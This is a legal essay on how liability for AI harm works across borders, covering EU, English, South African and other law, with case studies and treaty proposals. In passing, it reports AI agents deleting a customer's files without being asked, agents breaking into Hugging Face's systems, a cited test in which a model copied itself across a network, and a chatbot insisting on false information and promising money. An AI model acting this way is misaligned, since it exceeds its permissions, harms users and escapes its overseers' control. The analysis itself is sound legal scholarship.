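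A claim's legal category sometimes matters less than it seems to. The British Columbia tribunal treated the Air Canada chatbot's wrong answer to Jake Moffatt as a tort. A court in the EU would put a false statement made before a contract in a separate category, but would normally apply the law that governs the contract.

The choice matters more for people who have no contract of their own, such as the customer's brother if he had kept his photographs in her account. German law sometimes lets such people rely on someone else's contract that protects them. The European Commission's *Application of Regulation (EC) No 864/2007* (2025), a review of the EU's choice-of-law rules for torts, lists these claims among those that courts cannot yet confidently classify as contractual or non-contractual.

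The rules under review are in *Regulation (EC) No 864/2007* (2007), usually called Rome II, which Britain kept after leaving the EU. The rules don't cover defamation or violations of privacy, because the member states could not agree how to balance reputation against free speech, so each country uses its own rule for cases like the one about Grok's post. The Commission found that claimants often sue wherever the law suits them best.

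If a chatbot's false statement about someone is published only abroad, an English court normally allows a defamation claim only if the statement is actionable under both English law and the law of the place of publication. The claim can therefore fail if either country does not treat the company running the chatbot as a publisher. This is one of the few rules under which a difference in definitions directly defeats a claim, although the claimant may still be able to sue elsewhere.

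### Which country's law applies

For damage caused by a product, Rome II first applies the law of the country where the victim lives, if the product was on sale there. Otherwise the court looks to the country where the victim acquired the product, and then to the country where the damage occurred, in each case only if the product was on sale there. If the victim and the defendant live in the same country, its law normally applies instead. A defendant who could not reasonably have foreseen sales in the country chosen by these rules can insist on the law of its home country.

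Even an English court would therefore apply German product law to the Leipzig customer's claim against a London firm, although the firm's customers in Leeds have no similar law to rely on. It would likewise apply South African product law to the Durban customer's claim.

This works only if the agent is a "product" under Rome II, which does not define the word. The dispute that the European Commission reports is instead over whether the exact item that caused the damage must have been on sale in the country, or only others of its type. A German judge seems unlikely to exclude software now that EU product law explicitly includes it, but an English judge guided by the 1987 act might.

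The general rule for torts would then apply the law of the country where the damage occurs. According to the recitals of Rome II, for property this is the country where the property was damaged. If the files were on a server in Virginia, the firm could argue that Virginian law applied, and the customer would lose the benefit of the German definition. She would have a good counterargument, because the court can instead apply the law of a country with which the case is manifestly more closely connected, and a contract between the parties can establish that connection. German law would normally protect her under her consumer contract. She has no contract with the developer, so her argument against it is weaker.

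She can also lose the German definition by oversight. English courts expect the parties to raise foreign law and prove it, usually through an expert. If neither side does, the judge applies English law. An expert could easily cost more than the €2,000 at stake.

Under Rome II, the applicable law also determines who may be liable for their own acts, and on what basis. A judge who applies the German definition of "product" must therefore also use the German list of liable companies, not an English view of who made the product. Rome II still requires the court to take account, as a matter of fact, of the safety rules in force where and when the defendant acted.

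If a faulty update deletes files in twenty countries at once, a court hearing a group action may have to apply a different law to each claimant's loss. The Commission notes that this makes cases longer and more expensive.

In October 2020 the European Parliament proposed special choice-of-law rules for AI, which von Hein (2020) criticised in *Forward to the Past*. In its 2025 review, the Commission concluded that it was probably too early for such rules. Most member states had seen few cases involving AI, and some wondered why a deliberately technology-neutral regulation needed a separate rule for it. The withdrawn AI Liability Directive contained no choice-of-law rules.

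### Whether that law covers the deletion

Germany has implemented the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), in a new act that covers cloud services (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). Because her photographs were private, the customer can claim the specialist's €2,000 fee, but she would have no such loss if she could have downloaded a backup for free.

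If the agent had gone on sale before 9 December 2026, she would have to claim under the old German act of 1989. The law firm Reed Smith notes that the reform removes that act's €500 deductible for property damage. Under the old act, she would therefore receive only €1,500, even if a judge accepted that the agent was a product and the files were property.

In England, the customer in Leeds cannot use product law, but she has a good case in contract because the firm let the agent delete files without asking. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, a trader must repair the damage or pay compensation if its digital content damages a customer's other digital content in a way that reasonable care would have prevented. If the court treats the agent as a service, the firm must still have used reasonable care. UK data protection law offers another route if the firm's security was inadequate.

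South Africa's Consumer Protection Act makes producers, importers, distributors and retailers strictly liable for harm from defective goods, including the loss of property. It has no rule on whether private files are property, but its definition of goods includes data encoded on any medium, so the customer in Durban can reasonably argue that they are. She is also a paying customer, so she avoids the problem that defeated the cyclist hurt by the power line.

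None of these claims depends on whether the agent is an "AI system". That term matters for the AI Act. Under Article 2, the Act binds providers who place AI systems on the EU market, wherever they are established, so it covers the London firm's sales in Germany. It also covers providers and deployers outside the EU if their system's output is used in the EU. If a London agency ranks job applicants with its own AI and sends the list to an employer in Frankfurt, the agency may be covered even though it has never sold the system.

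The article requires only that the output "is used" in the EU, while the recitals refer to output intended for use there. If a customer forwards a result to Paris without telling the provider, the provider could therefore argue that it is not covered. The Act also would not reach the agency if its ranking program only carried out rules that people had written, because the program would not meet the definition of an AI system.

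The AI Act doesn't provide compensation, but a breach of it can help a claimant indirectly. Under the product liability directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if it breaks mandatory safety rules intended to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. The Act's main duty for a file-sorting agent is to disclose that it is an AI. That duty isn't intended to prevent the loss of photographs, so breaching it wouldn't trigger the presumption in a claim for lost photographs.

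### Whether the judgment can cross the border

A German judgment is easy to enforce elsewhere in the EU, so if the London firm has a bank account in Dublin, the Leipzig customer can pursue the money there. If all the firm's assets are in Britain, she needs the Hague Judgments Convention of 2019. Britain implemented it through *The Recognition and Enforcement of Judgments (2019 Hague Convention etc.) Regulations 2024* (2024), which reproduce its text. In Britain the convention covers only judgments from proceedings that began on or after 1 July 2025, as a minister confirmed in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 1st July 2025* (2025).

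The convention bars English judges from reopening the merits of a German judgment, but they need only enforce it if it meets one of the convention's conditions. The condition for torts covers only death, physical injury and damage to or loss of tangible property, and the act that directly caused the harm must have occurred in the country that gave the judgment. The customer's files are not tangible, and the firm made its decisions about the agent in London. So although a German court can award her €2,000 under a law that counts lost data as damage, the English courts need not enforce the award under the convention.

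A contract judgment has better prospects. It qualifies if the firm performed the contract, or should have performed it, in Germany, unless the firm's activities clearly had no purposeful and substantial connection with Germany. Any place of performance the parties agreed on takes priority, so a clause that places the service in London could keep the judgment from qualifying. If the customer relies on data protection law, the firm may argue that the case concerns privacy, which the convention excludes along with defamation.

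The firm might do better to ignore the German proceedings than to defend them, because England's older rules, which the convention leaves in place, generally enforce a judgment against a defendant who chose to take part. The convention also covers defendants who argue the merits without contesting jurisdiction, unless an objection would obviously have failed, as it would under the EU's consumer rule. The simplest way to avoid these difficulties is to sue in London and ask the judge to apply German law.

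The convention doesn't help against the developer. According to the HCCH's status table for its *Convention on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Judgments* (2019), the United States signed in March 2022 but had not ratified it by May 2025, and South Africa had not signed. California's courts enforce foreign money judgments under a state statute, but only if the foreign court had jurisdiction over the defendant by American standards. Defamation judgments face a stricter federal test that protects free speech. The Hamburg order against xAI would be hard to enforce in California, and because it is an interim order, it also does not count as a judgment under the convention.

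Regulators have a similar problem because the convention doesn't cover administrative matters. A European authority that fined the London firm under the AI Act could not use the convention to collect the money in Britain. Ofcom has had the same difficulty collecting its fines abroad.

### The same €2,000 in three countries

The table gives each customer's best claims and the most likely obstacle.

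| Customer in | Against the London firm | Against the Californian developer | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leipzig | Contract, where the firm must disprove fault; strict product liability | Strict liability for a defective component | Enforcing a German product judgment in England |
| Leeds | Contract, if the firm did not take reasonable care | Negligence | Software is probably not a product, so there is no strict claim |
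| Durban | Contract; strict liability if files count as property | Possibly strict liability as a producer | Suing in London, and the cost of proving South African law |

On these facts, all three have a good chance of recovering the €2,000 from the London firm, because it was careless to let the agent delete files without being asked. The customer in Durban may not need an expert on South African law. If the firm's terms specify English law, she can rely on it in London, though she normally keeps her own country's mandatory consumer protections.

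The result changes if the firm was careful, for example if it had tested the agent thoroughly and required confirmation for every deletion, but a rare malfunction bypassed the confirmation. The customer in Leipzig could still win without proving fault, and the one in Durban might. The customer in Leeds would probably lose because of the British definition of a product, since the files and the malfunction are the same in all three cases. The result would be the same if the model had come from a developer in Cambridge, so the border isn't the reason she loses.

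The developer is harder to hold liable in all three countries. In Germany, the customer must show that the model was defective and made the whole agent defective. If the model did what its documentation described and the firm gave it more access than was safe, the fault lies in the firm's design and the developer has a defence. In England, a court may treat the lost files as a financial loss, for which strangers are seldom liable in negligence. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, gives a similar example, in which a company in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an American open model. The local company is the clearer defendant, while the developer's responsibility is unsettled. Tran concludes that national liability rules are increasingly inadequate for cross-border harm. That may well be right for disasters, but a solvent local company can be enough for a customer seeking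 compensation for deleted photographs.

### Changing one fact at a time

Suppose first that the agent, instead of deleting anything, spends €2,000 of the customer's money on flights she didn't want and can't cancel. The German and South African customers lose their product claims because, like Moffatt, they have only a financial loss. The English customer had no product claim to begin with. All three still have a contract with the firm. Tort claims also become harder to assign to a country. In 2025 the European Commission found no clear case law on where a purely financial loss occurs. These obstacles come from definitions of damage, not of AI agency, and apply equally to a faulty kettle that costs its owner a day's wages without hurting her.

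If the case again involves the photographs but the London firm is insolvent, each customer becomes an ordinary creditor and may receive a few hundred euros or nothing. If the firm had liability insurance, an English statute may let customers claim directly from the insurer, wherever they live. The definition of a product now matters more, because it determines whether customers can sue a second company without proving fault. The customer in Leipzig can claim the full €2,000 from the developer if its model was defective, since the directive makes each liable company responsible for the whole amount. The customer in Leeds would have to prove that the developer was negligent. The directive allows but doesn't require member states to set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent companies.

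The directive is supposed to give victims someone in the EU to claim from, and according to EUbusiness's summary, there is always such an operator. A cloud service sold directly from London fits this poorly, because the firm needs no separate importer and the directive's last resort is a company that stores, packs or dispatches goods. If the customer had bought the agent through an online marketplace, she might have a claim against the marketplace, but only if it looked like the seller and failed to name an operator in the EU within a month of her request.

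Finally, suppose the firm is solvent again but the developer has no assets outside California. The three customers can still collect the whole sum from the firm. If the firm were insolvent, the customer in Leipzig would have to enforce her judgment in California, where lawyers' fees would probably exceed €2,000.

She may be able to sue the model developer's representative in the EU. The AI Act requires most foreign providers of general-purpose models to appoint one by written mandate, so the developer would need a representative even if the London firm had none for its agent. The product liability directive makes a foreign manufacturer's authorised representative liable for defective products, and defines the term as someone established in the EU with a written mandate for "specified tasks". That wording supports counting the same representative under both laws, but a court would have to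 agree, and the representative might be a small service company with little money.

| Change to the facts | Effect on the claims | Where the obstacle comes from |
|---|---|---|
| The loss is purely financial | Product claims fail everywhere; contract claims remain | The definition of damage |
| The London firm is insolvent | The customer in Leipzig has a strict claim against the developer, the one in Leeds does not | Lack of money, made worse in England by the definition of a product |
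| The developer has no assets abroad | None while the firm can pay | The location of the assets |

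## Do mismatched definitions leave nobody responsible?

If the London firm was careful, the customer in Leeds probably loses her claim while the customer in Leipzig can still win. English law gives her that answer with or without a border. Some writers on AI suggest something stronger: that responsibility for an AI's act can vanish between countries because each country defines AI, or the things around it, differently. In full, the argument would be:

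1. Definitions differ between countries in ways that change who wins and who loses.
2. An AI's act can cause harm that touches several countries.
3. Each country whose law could apply has definitions that leave the act out.
4. No general rule of contract or negligence covers the act either.
5. Therefore nobody is responsible for the harm.

Writers usually make only part of the case that mismatched definitions leave nobody responsible. Tran argues that cross-border harm is inherent in AI supply chains. Osmond and Jego expect faulty definitions to shift liability from companies that control the risks to companies that don't. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that responsibility for autonomous agents may become too diffuse to have any force.

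The conclusion follows, but premises 3 and 4 would be enough to reach it. If no country's special or general rules cover an act, nobody is responsible for it, even if all the countries use the same definitions. Different definitions should make this less likely, because an act outside one country's definition may fall within another's. A mismatch can therefore do harm only if something stops the victim from relying on the law that covers her case. This sometimes happens, because a court normally applies one country's law to each claim and the victim doesn't get to choose it.

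### Whose status matters

Some definitions do change outcomes. The customer in Leeds has to prove carelessness because software is probably not a "product" in Britain. But that dispute is about the meaning of "product", and the duty falls on the producer. Duties in contract, negligence and data protection law also fall on people and companies, so the AI's own status seldom matters.

The Solicitors Journal found no court decision directly about a loss caused by an AI agent, but it cites older automation cases in which judges looked to the people or companies behind the machine. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), a driver made a contract through a ticket machine with the company that ran the car park. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), trading programs in Singapore had struck deals at about 250 times the market price after a failure in one company's systems. Most of the judges considered what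 the programmer had known when writing the program to decide whether the mistake undid the deals.

The best reply comes from Alexander and colleagues, who argue that tracing an object's effects to a person works well when people control the object and can predict what it will do. The program in *Quoine* followed fixed rules, so it made sense to ask what its programmer had in mind. The developer of a language model has nothing in mind about a particular trade, so courts in different countries may hold different people responsible. Alexander and colleagues expect such conflicts to become more common. They give the example of people who want to marry companion robots or leave them an inheritance, which some countries might allow and others refuse.

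They may well be right, but they predict disagreement over who is responsible, and when two countries name different people, the victim still has someone to pursue. A more dangerous difference would arise if one country made the AI itself answerable, an option that *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* raises for cases where responsibility is otherwise too diffuse. If that country also released the company behind the AI from liability, a foreign court that had to apply its law might find that the only responsible party was an AI with no money. The AI would still be legally responsible, so this would strictly be a failure to collect rather than an accountability gap, but the victim would get nothing.

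### Overlap between countries

AI harms can clearly affect several countries, but it is much less likely that every country's definitions miss the same act, because modern regulators claim authority over anyone who serves their market.

The standalone version of Grok is a fair test of this question because the Online Safety Act mostly does not cover chatbots that talk to one user at a time. Ofcom's *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (2026) reports that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) began investigating both X and xAI on the day Ofcom explained this limit. The ICO is examining how the companies developed and deployed Grok, including whether they built in safeguards against harmful manipulated images of real people. Its powers depend on the use of personal data, so they can apply whether or not a chatbot's users can share content with each other. The European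 Commission had opened an investigation a week earlier.

Companies tend to complain of too many rules. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) lists the EU AI Act, American executive orders and sector guidance, and China's cybersecurity law among the obligations that a global organisation faces at once. It cites research by Lim that found regulation became more fragmented between 2023 and 2025. This fragmentation is expensive for companies and may confuse victims, but it is evidence against the idea that no law covers the harms.

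One reply is that a regulator can fine xAI without any of the money reaching the woman in the picture. She may have her own claim under data protection law, but she would have to bring it herself. A stronger reply, from Tran, is that countries differ greatly in the capacity of their courts and institutions and in how well their insurance markets work. The overlap is extensive in London and Brussels, but a patient in a poorer country who follows bad advice from a chatbot built on a foreign model may have a valid claim and no practical way to bring it. A better definition of AI, however, would not increase the capacity of her country's courts.

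### What general law still covers

A narrowly drawn AI statute rarely displaces the ordinary law of contract and negligence. In December 2025 the Hangzhou Internet Court rejected both of a claimant's arguments about definitions but still considered the claim under general law.

In June of that year, a man asked a Chinese chatbot about university admissions. The chatbot gave him wrong information about a campus and insisted it was right when he objected. It then promised him 100,000 yuan if the information was wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), a commentary by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, explains the court's reasoning.

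The judges held that an AI cannot make a binding promise because it is not a legal person. They found that the company had not promised to pay either, since it had not used the chatbot to communicate any intention to pay, and the user could not reasonably rely on the chatbot's statement. They also held that the chatbot was a service and not a product, partly because its output has no stable quality that anyone could inspect, and so ruled out strict liability.

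They then applied the ordinary fault rule in China's Civil Code and found that the company had put warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the interface, and had used the industry's usual methods to improve accuracy. The user had also shown no real loss. He lost for reasons that would also have defeated a claim against a careful human adviser. Calling a chatbot a service does not protect its operator from every claim. Ivy Liang, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, points to Chinese copyright cases that AI platforms lost after users uploaded pictures of the superhero Ultraman to train models that produced look-alikes.

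English lawyers have considered whether an AI's autonomy could break the causal link between a company's carelessness and the harm. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) explains that a knife manufacturer is not normally liable for a stabbing, because the criminal's own decision comes in between. An AI's autonomous act is a little like that decision, but the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks the developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. The difference is sensible, since a stabbing victim can at least sue the criminal, while a person harmed by an AI can't sue the AI.

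Australia's government has been similarly confident. In October 2025 its Treasury found that general consumer law was "broadly fit-for-purpose" for AI, in the words of Gilbert + Tobin's *AI and the Australian Consumer Law*. MLex's *Australian consumers well-protected from risks of AI-enabled goods, report finds* (2025) adds that the Treasury considered the law's protections at least as strong as those of the EU, Britain and Singapore. The Treasury is not a neutral judge of its own government's law, but Australian consumer law does cover the same issues that a special AI law might.

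Proving who is responsible is a bigger difficulty than mismatched definitions. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a "legal attribution gap" that arises when agents deal with other agents. For each act, a court may need to know which person the agent was acting for, whether that person had authority to do the act, and whether one agent had passed the authority to another. Existing technical protocols and paperwork don't record this information as fast as agents work. Suppose a builder's purchasing agent hires a delivery company's agent, which hires a third agent, and at some point a customer's data is lost. Negligence law makes the careless company liable, but the customer may never find out which company that was.

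The Law Commission raised a related problem in 2025. It thinks long supply chains can make it difficult even to say who should be responsible, according to PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges*. A border makes both problems worse, since the records may be in another country. But both would arise within one country that had consistent definitions, and shared definitions would not produce the missing records.

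### Where a gap could still open

General law leaves a gap when nobody was careless. Suppose the visitor's leg was broken by a lorry after a bad signal from a port program made by a developer in Hamburg. If the program was defective, German law would make the developer compensate a German victim, however careful the developer had been. The English visitor can't use that rule, because Rome II's rule for products and its general rule for torts both normally lead to English law when the victim lives and was injured in England. A court in Hamburg would apply English law too.

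Under English law, then, "the risk of harm lies where it falls", as the taskforce quoted by Freshfields puts it. English rules alone create this accountability gap, and she would also lose if the developer were in Leeds. The mismatch still matters to her, because another country has a rule under which she would have been compensated, but no court is likely to apply it.

In defamation, a mismatch could also leave nobody responsible by itself. Suppose a chatbot on a foreign news site tells readers in that country that an Englishwoman is a fraudster, and that English law treats only the AI company as the publisher while the other country's law treats only the news site as the publisher. Either law alone would give her a defendant. But an English court normally needs both laws to support the claim, so she would lose against the AI company because of the foreign law and against the news site because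 of English law.

English judges can relax this rule in exceptional cases, and she can sue the news site in its own country. The laws that could apply therefore don't all leave a gap, though her case comes closest to what the argument describes.

### From DABUS to liability

The DABUS decisions are the best-known disagreement about AI between legal systems, but they do not show that courts will split in the same way over liability, because they concern who may receive a right, not who bears a duty. If nobody qualifies as the inventor of Thaler's container, there is no patent and anyone may make the container, a result courts can accept. If nobody bears a duty, an injured person goes unpaid, and judges try harder to avoid that, as the court in Munich did with Google's summaries.

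The finding that an AI is not a person also has different effects in patent and liability cases. The courts that ruled against Thaler held that an inventor must be a person, which ended his case. In a liability case, the next step is to look for a responsible company.

If views on inventorship did predict views on liability, countries that agree about DABUS should also agree about software as a product.

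| Place | Machine as inventor | Stand-alone software as a product |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Patent granted with DABUS as inventor | Yes, but strict liability protects only consumers |
| Australia | Refused | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Refused | Probably not |
| Europe | Refused by the EPO | Yes, under the EU's revised directive |

South Africa granted Thaler's patent and Australia's patent office refused it, yet both countries name software in their consumer statutes. Britain and the EU's member states belong to the same patent convention and reached the same result on DABUS, but they disagree about software. Outside these four, China's patent office refused Thaler's application, as Australia's did, but judges in Hangzhou declined to call a chatbot a product. Four places are a small sample, and the South African grant is poor evidence of what South African law means by "inventor". Still,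 Britain and the EU show that agreement on who can be an inventor doesn't guarantee agreement on whether software is a product.

Britain may soon treat software and AI systems as products under its liability law. The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) describe the 1987 act as "no longer fit for purpose", and its *Product liability* consultation, which opened in October 2026, provisionally proposes this change. Parliament could adopt it without changing the law on inventors.

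### Documented cases

There is no known documented case of someone going without a remedy because of a gap between two countries' definitions. The clearest loss caused by a definition happened within one country.

June Rodgers's son was murdered, allegedly by a man whom a New Jersey court had released before trial a few days earlier. The state's courts were using the Public Safety Assessment, a formula that estimates the risk that a defendant will abscond or endanger the public. Rodgers brought a claim under New Jersey's strict liability statute against the foundation responsible for the formula. In *June Rodgers v. Christopher Christie* (2020), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of her claim because the formula was not a "product". It was not sold commercially, which she had not contested, and it was neither a physical object nor anything like one. The court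 did not decide whether the formula had caused her son's death.

Her product claim failed because the judges relied on a rule that information, guidance and recommendations are not products. That rule treats human and machine advice alike, so a handbook with the same advice would have been no easier to sue over. She had also sued two officials, and a judge dismissed those claims but left her free to bring them again. Her case therefore does not meet the definition of an accountability gap, although nobody paid her.

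Tran describes only one personal claim across a border. An Australian mayor considered suing OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a foreign bribery scandal, but he didn't go ahead. Tran takes the episode to show how complex such disputes are, because a court would have had to settle jurisdiction, applicable law and whether the company was responsible for the chatbot's words. These disputes are complex, but nobody refused the mayor a remedy. If he had won in Australia, he might have struggled to enforce the judgment in California, because the federal test for foreign defamation judgments is strict.

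The table sorts these cases with others from the last few years.

| Case | Across a border? | What stood in the way | Kind of problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rodgers and the bail formula | No | "Product" did not cover the formula | Limit of the law for humans and machines alike |
| The Hangzhou chatbot | No | No fault and no proven loss | None |
| The Australian mayor | Yes | He did not sue | Untested; possibly enforcement |
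| Standalone Grok | Yes | The Online Safety Act did not cover it | Hole in one statute that other laws partly filled |
| Clearview AI's face database | Yes | Privacy laws differ | Conflict |
| Ofcom's unpaid fines | Yes | Providers abroad do not pay | Enforcement failure, not specific to AI |
| The Hugging Face break-in | Yes | Computer crime laws require a human's intent | Probable gap in criminal law; civil claims pending |

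The break-in comes closest to leaving nobody responsible. Krook has "no doubt" that AI agents create a responsibility gap in criminal law, and the incident partly supports him. But the British and American offences fail for the same reason, so the gap comes from definitions that agree rather than from a mismatch. California's lawsuit may still make OpenAI answer for the break-in.

The lack of documented cases is only moderate evidence that mismatches do little harm. AI agents are new and lawsuits take years. If a lawyer tells an injured client that software is probably not a product, or that a foreign judgment would cost too much to enforce, the client may never sue, and there will be no ruling. Claims as small as the €2,000 for the lost photographs are the least likely to be documented.

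## Proposals for closing the gaps between countries

Differences in how countries define AI agency seldom defeat a victim's claim by themselves, so a proposal that only aligns the definitions will help few people. More often, the obstacle is that every company took reasonable care, the records are missing, or a judgment would cost more to enforce than it is worth. The table compares four kinds of proposal.

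| Proposal | What it would fix | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| A shared definition of an AI system | Doubt about which AI laws cover a product | Nearly all claims for compensation |
| A treaty on whose act an AI's act is | Disputes in which each company points to another | Operators who are bankrupt or whom nobody can find |
| Records of whom an agent acts for | Victims who can't tell which company was involved | Unregistered agents, and the question of who is liable |
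| Compensation without proof of fault | Harm that happens although everyone was careful | Disputes over who funds it and which harms count |

### A shared definition

Because the EU, South Korea and Texas all use versions of the OECD's wording, a company that sells a chatbot in all three can expect it to count as an AI system in each. That saves legal fees and makes it easier for regulators to discuss the same product. Texas still requires much less of the company than the EU does.

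The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has put nearly the same wording into a treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The Dutch government's treaty database on Overheid.nl listed 21 signatories on 23 October 2026, including the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan and the EU, but not Australia, South Africa or China. Only the EU had ratified the convention, on 15 May 2026, and it was not in force.

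The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, according to an encyclopedia article of the same name. The EU is not a member state, so member states must supply at least three of the four ratifications still missing. Even if four countries ratified this December, a waiting period of just over three months means the convention would not apply before April 2027.

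The convention covers public authorities and those acting for them, but lets each party choose how to deal with other private actors. According to Overheid.nl, the EU will rely mainly on the AI Act, Norway will apply the convention's principles to companies, and Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures". A private bank's credit-scoring system could therefore meet the same definition in all three places, while the bank has different duties in each.

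Article 1 of the text published by the Council of the European Union lets parties use measures that apply "irrespective of the type of technology used". A country could comply partly through laws that never mention AI. This flexibility is sensible, but it makes the shared definition less important than it might seem.

The convention also does not settle how to read the definition. The Council of Europe (2024) published an explanatory report that comments on each article but is not an authoritative interpretation. Two countries could still disagree about whether a program of hand-written rules "infers" anything. Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights* reported complaints that the treaty lacks enforcement mechanisms and creates loopholes.

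A treaty definition could also go out of date. The OECD revised its definition after four years, and the US Congress still uses the old one. Supporters can fairly reply that companies would spend less complying with one imperfect definition than with dozens of better ones, but that saving has little to do with victims.

In the example of the English visitor, her leg was broken because a port's program, made in Hamburg, gave a bad signal. Her claim against the developer would be no stronger if England adopted the convention's definition. She would gain far more if Parliament made software a "product", as the Law Commission has provisionally proposed, and that would not need any other country's agreement.

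### A treaty on whose act it is

A law can also say whose act an AI's act is without deciding whether the program counts as AI. The UN Model Law does this for contracts, and California's AB 316 stops defendants from using an AI's autonomy as an excuse. Neither is a treaty. A treaty that covered injuries and false statements as well as contracts would need several things:

- **A scope based on what the system does**, such as acting without a person reviewing each step. Otherwise the argument over the word "AI" would return.
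- **One role that is responsible to outsiders, with another in reserve.** The first could be the business that puts the system to use. Its supplier could be responsible if nobody can find that business.
- **A ban on contracting out.** The Model Law lets the parties agree on their own rule, which suits a buyer and a seller. A visitor hit by a lorry hasn't agreed to anything.
- **A statement of what follows from attribution.** If the treaty said only that the program's signal was the port's act, an English claimant would still have to prove carelessness. If it made the port liable as it would be for an employee who gave the same signal, she would win whenever that employee would have been careless.
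- **Rules on courts and judgments.** The conventions on nuclear accidents, which Tran examines as a model for AI, concentrate claims in the country where the accident happened. Members of an AI treaty would also have to enforce each other's judgments, including those for lost data, which the Hague Judgments Convention's condition for torts doesn't cover.

The treaty would also have to deal with countries that joined a rival treaty. According to Tran, two groups of countries had separate nuclear conventions until the late 1980s, and an accident in a country from one group did not automatically create liability for damage in the other.

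The fourth requirement would help victims the most because it directly addresses the accountability gap. Its test is what would have happened if a human had done the same thing, which works well for a traffic signal but is harder to apply to tasks no employee could do, such as comparing a million files in a minute.

Businesses would object that making a fixed role liable is unfair to those with little control over the AI. A small shop that rents an AI model can't see inside it, yet would pay for the model maker's mistakes. But the shop chose the supplier and can insure itself, while the victim could do neither. The shop could also claim the money back from the supplier, unless the supplier's standard terms prevent this, so the treaty might have to limit such terms too.

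A fixed role also avoids a problem with rules that make liability depend on how much control an operator has over its agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites the legal scholar Noam Kolt's warning about such rules, under which an operator can reduce its liability by controlling the agent less.

The treaty would help the Englishwoman whom a chatbot on a foreign news site calls a fraudster. She may lose in an English court because the two countries treat different companies as the publisher. If the treaty required both countries to treat the news site as the publisher, she could sue the same company under both laws.

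Governments are least likely to agree on defamation, which both Rome II and the Hague convention leave out. Negotiators could try to agree on who counts as the publisher of a statement without agreeing on which statements are lawful. A country could then accept the rule on publishers and keep its own protections for free speech. But governments that want to protect their technology companies would have a reason to resist even that rule.

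### Records of whom an agent acts for

A rule on attribution helps a victim only if the person responsible can be identified and found. The OECD holds that an AI system's objectives and development "can always be traced back to a human". That may be true in principle, but *Law at the Speed of AI* warns of orphan agents, whose deployers have died, dissolved, hidden their identity or never existed as legal persons.

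The paper divides the legal attribution gap it describes into six questions. The law must be able to answer them for every act of an agent, as fast as the agent works and with evidence a court can use. The paper's main example is a payment between two agents. Alice makes payments for ACME Bank, and Bob sends instructions for the bank's corporate customer, Globex. For each question, the table gives the paper's account of that payment with and without its proposed scheme.

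| Question | The payment today | The payment under the scheme |
|---|---|---|
| For which legal person does the agent act? | Access keys let the agents connect, but no register ties them to a company | A registry entry ties each agent to its company |
| Does that person have authority for the act, and has it been properly delegated? | The limits are in documents that the agents can't read | Software checks the limits before the payment |
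| Does that person have the legal capacity to act? | Not discussed | Not discussed |
| What rights and obligations follow? | The credit agreement is on paper | Software applies the credit agreement before the payment |
| Can anyone enforce them, and how? | Nothing checks the instructions against the delegation during the payment | A company can revoke its agent's authority at once |
| Who is liable for a loss, and for how much? | No record links the payment to an agent and its authority | Both companies hold matching records |

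In the proposed Autonomy Under Law Architecture, each company first enters its agent in a public registry that is independent of AI companies. The public entry shows no names but can be traced to a legal person. The company then writes a mandate for the agent, similar to an employment contract, in both ordinary wording and rules that software can check. Before each act, a program attached to the agent compares the act with the mandate, then allows it, blocks it, refers it to a person or passes the question to the system that holds the full record. When the agent deals with another company, it presents a signed credential, which that company's software verifies.

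There is some demand for this. The paper reports that banks have begun blocking outside agents from customers' accounts, partly because there is no agreed way to verify what a customer authorised. No national digital identity scheme yet covers AI agents, although Estonia is testing identity codes for them and Vietnam has a draft law that would extend electronic identity to software.

The obvious weakness of a register is that the most dangerous agents will not be on it. In a simplified test by Anthropic, which the paper cites, a freely available model copied itself to all eight machines in a network in four out of five trials. Nobody would have registered those copies. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that registered companies would refuse to deal with unregistered agents, so these agents would find it harder to get money, data and computing power as more companies joined. This would work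 against agents that try to buy things, but it might not have stopped the agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems.

The scheme's benefits are also unproven. Tests on a supercomputer are comparing it with existing controls, but the results are not yet available. A private company, Nooriam, developed the scheme's two communication protocols and maintains them. The paper suggests an independent standards body could take over.

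In the case of the builder's purchasing agent, where a customer's data was lost somewhere along a chain of three agents, good records would let investigators see which company's agent had the data and who had authorised it. But only the parties involved can see the full history, so the customer would probably have to ask a court, perhaps in another country, to order its disclosure.

She would still have to show that the company was liable. The paper concedes that its contracts may not help people who aren't parties to them, and that a company's own mandate does not determine what a reasonable company would have foreseen. Matching records are therefore good evidence on the sixth question but can't settle it. If two companies keep their records in different countries, their contract must also specify which system decides a disputed event, a choice the paper compares to choosing a court or a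 governing law.

### Compensation without proof of fault

None of these three proposals guarantees payment to someone harmed when everyone was careful, unless a treaty on attribution makes companies liable for an AI's actions as they would be for a careless employee's. A more direct approach is to compensate victims without asking who was at fault. Tran looks for models for this in fields that already deal with harm across borders.

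During the Covid-19 pandemic, international schemes compensated people for vaccine injuries without requiring them to prove fault. Claimants had one place to apply, even in countries with weak courts, and manufacturers could supply vaccines without expecting lawsuits worldwide.

Nuclear law relies on channelling, which means making one party exclusively liable. Under the Paris Convention of 1960, that party is the operator of the plant, so victims don't have to work out whether a supplier made the mistake. Several layers of money then stand behind the claim:

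| Layer | Minimum amount |
|---|---|
| The operator's private insurance | €700 million |
| The country's national cover | €500 million |
| Funds from the member countries together | €300 million |

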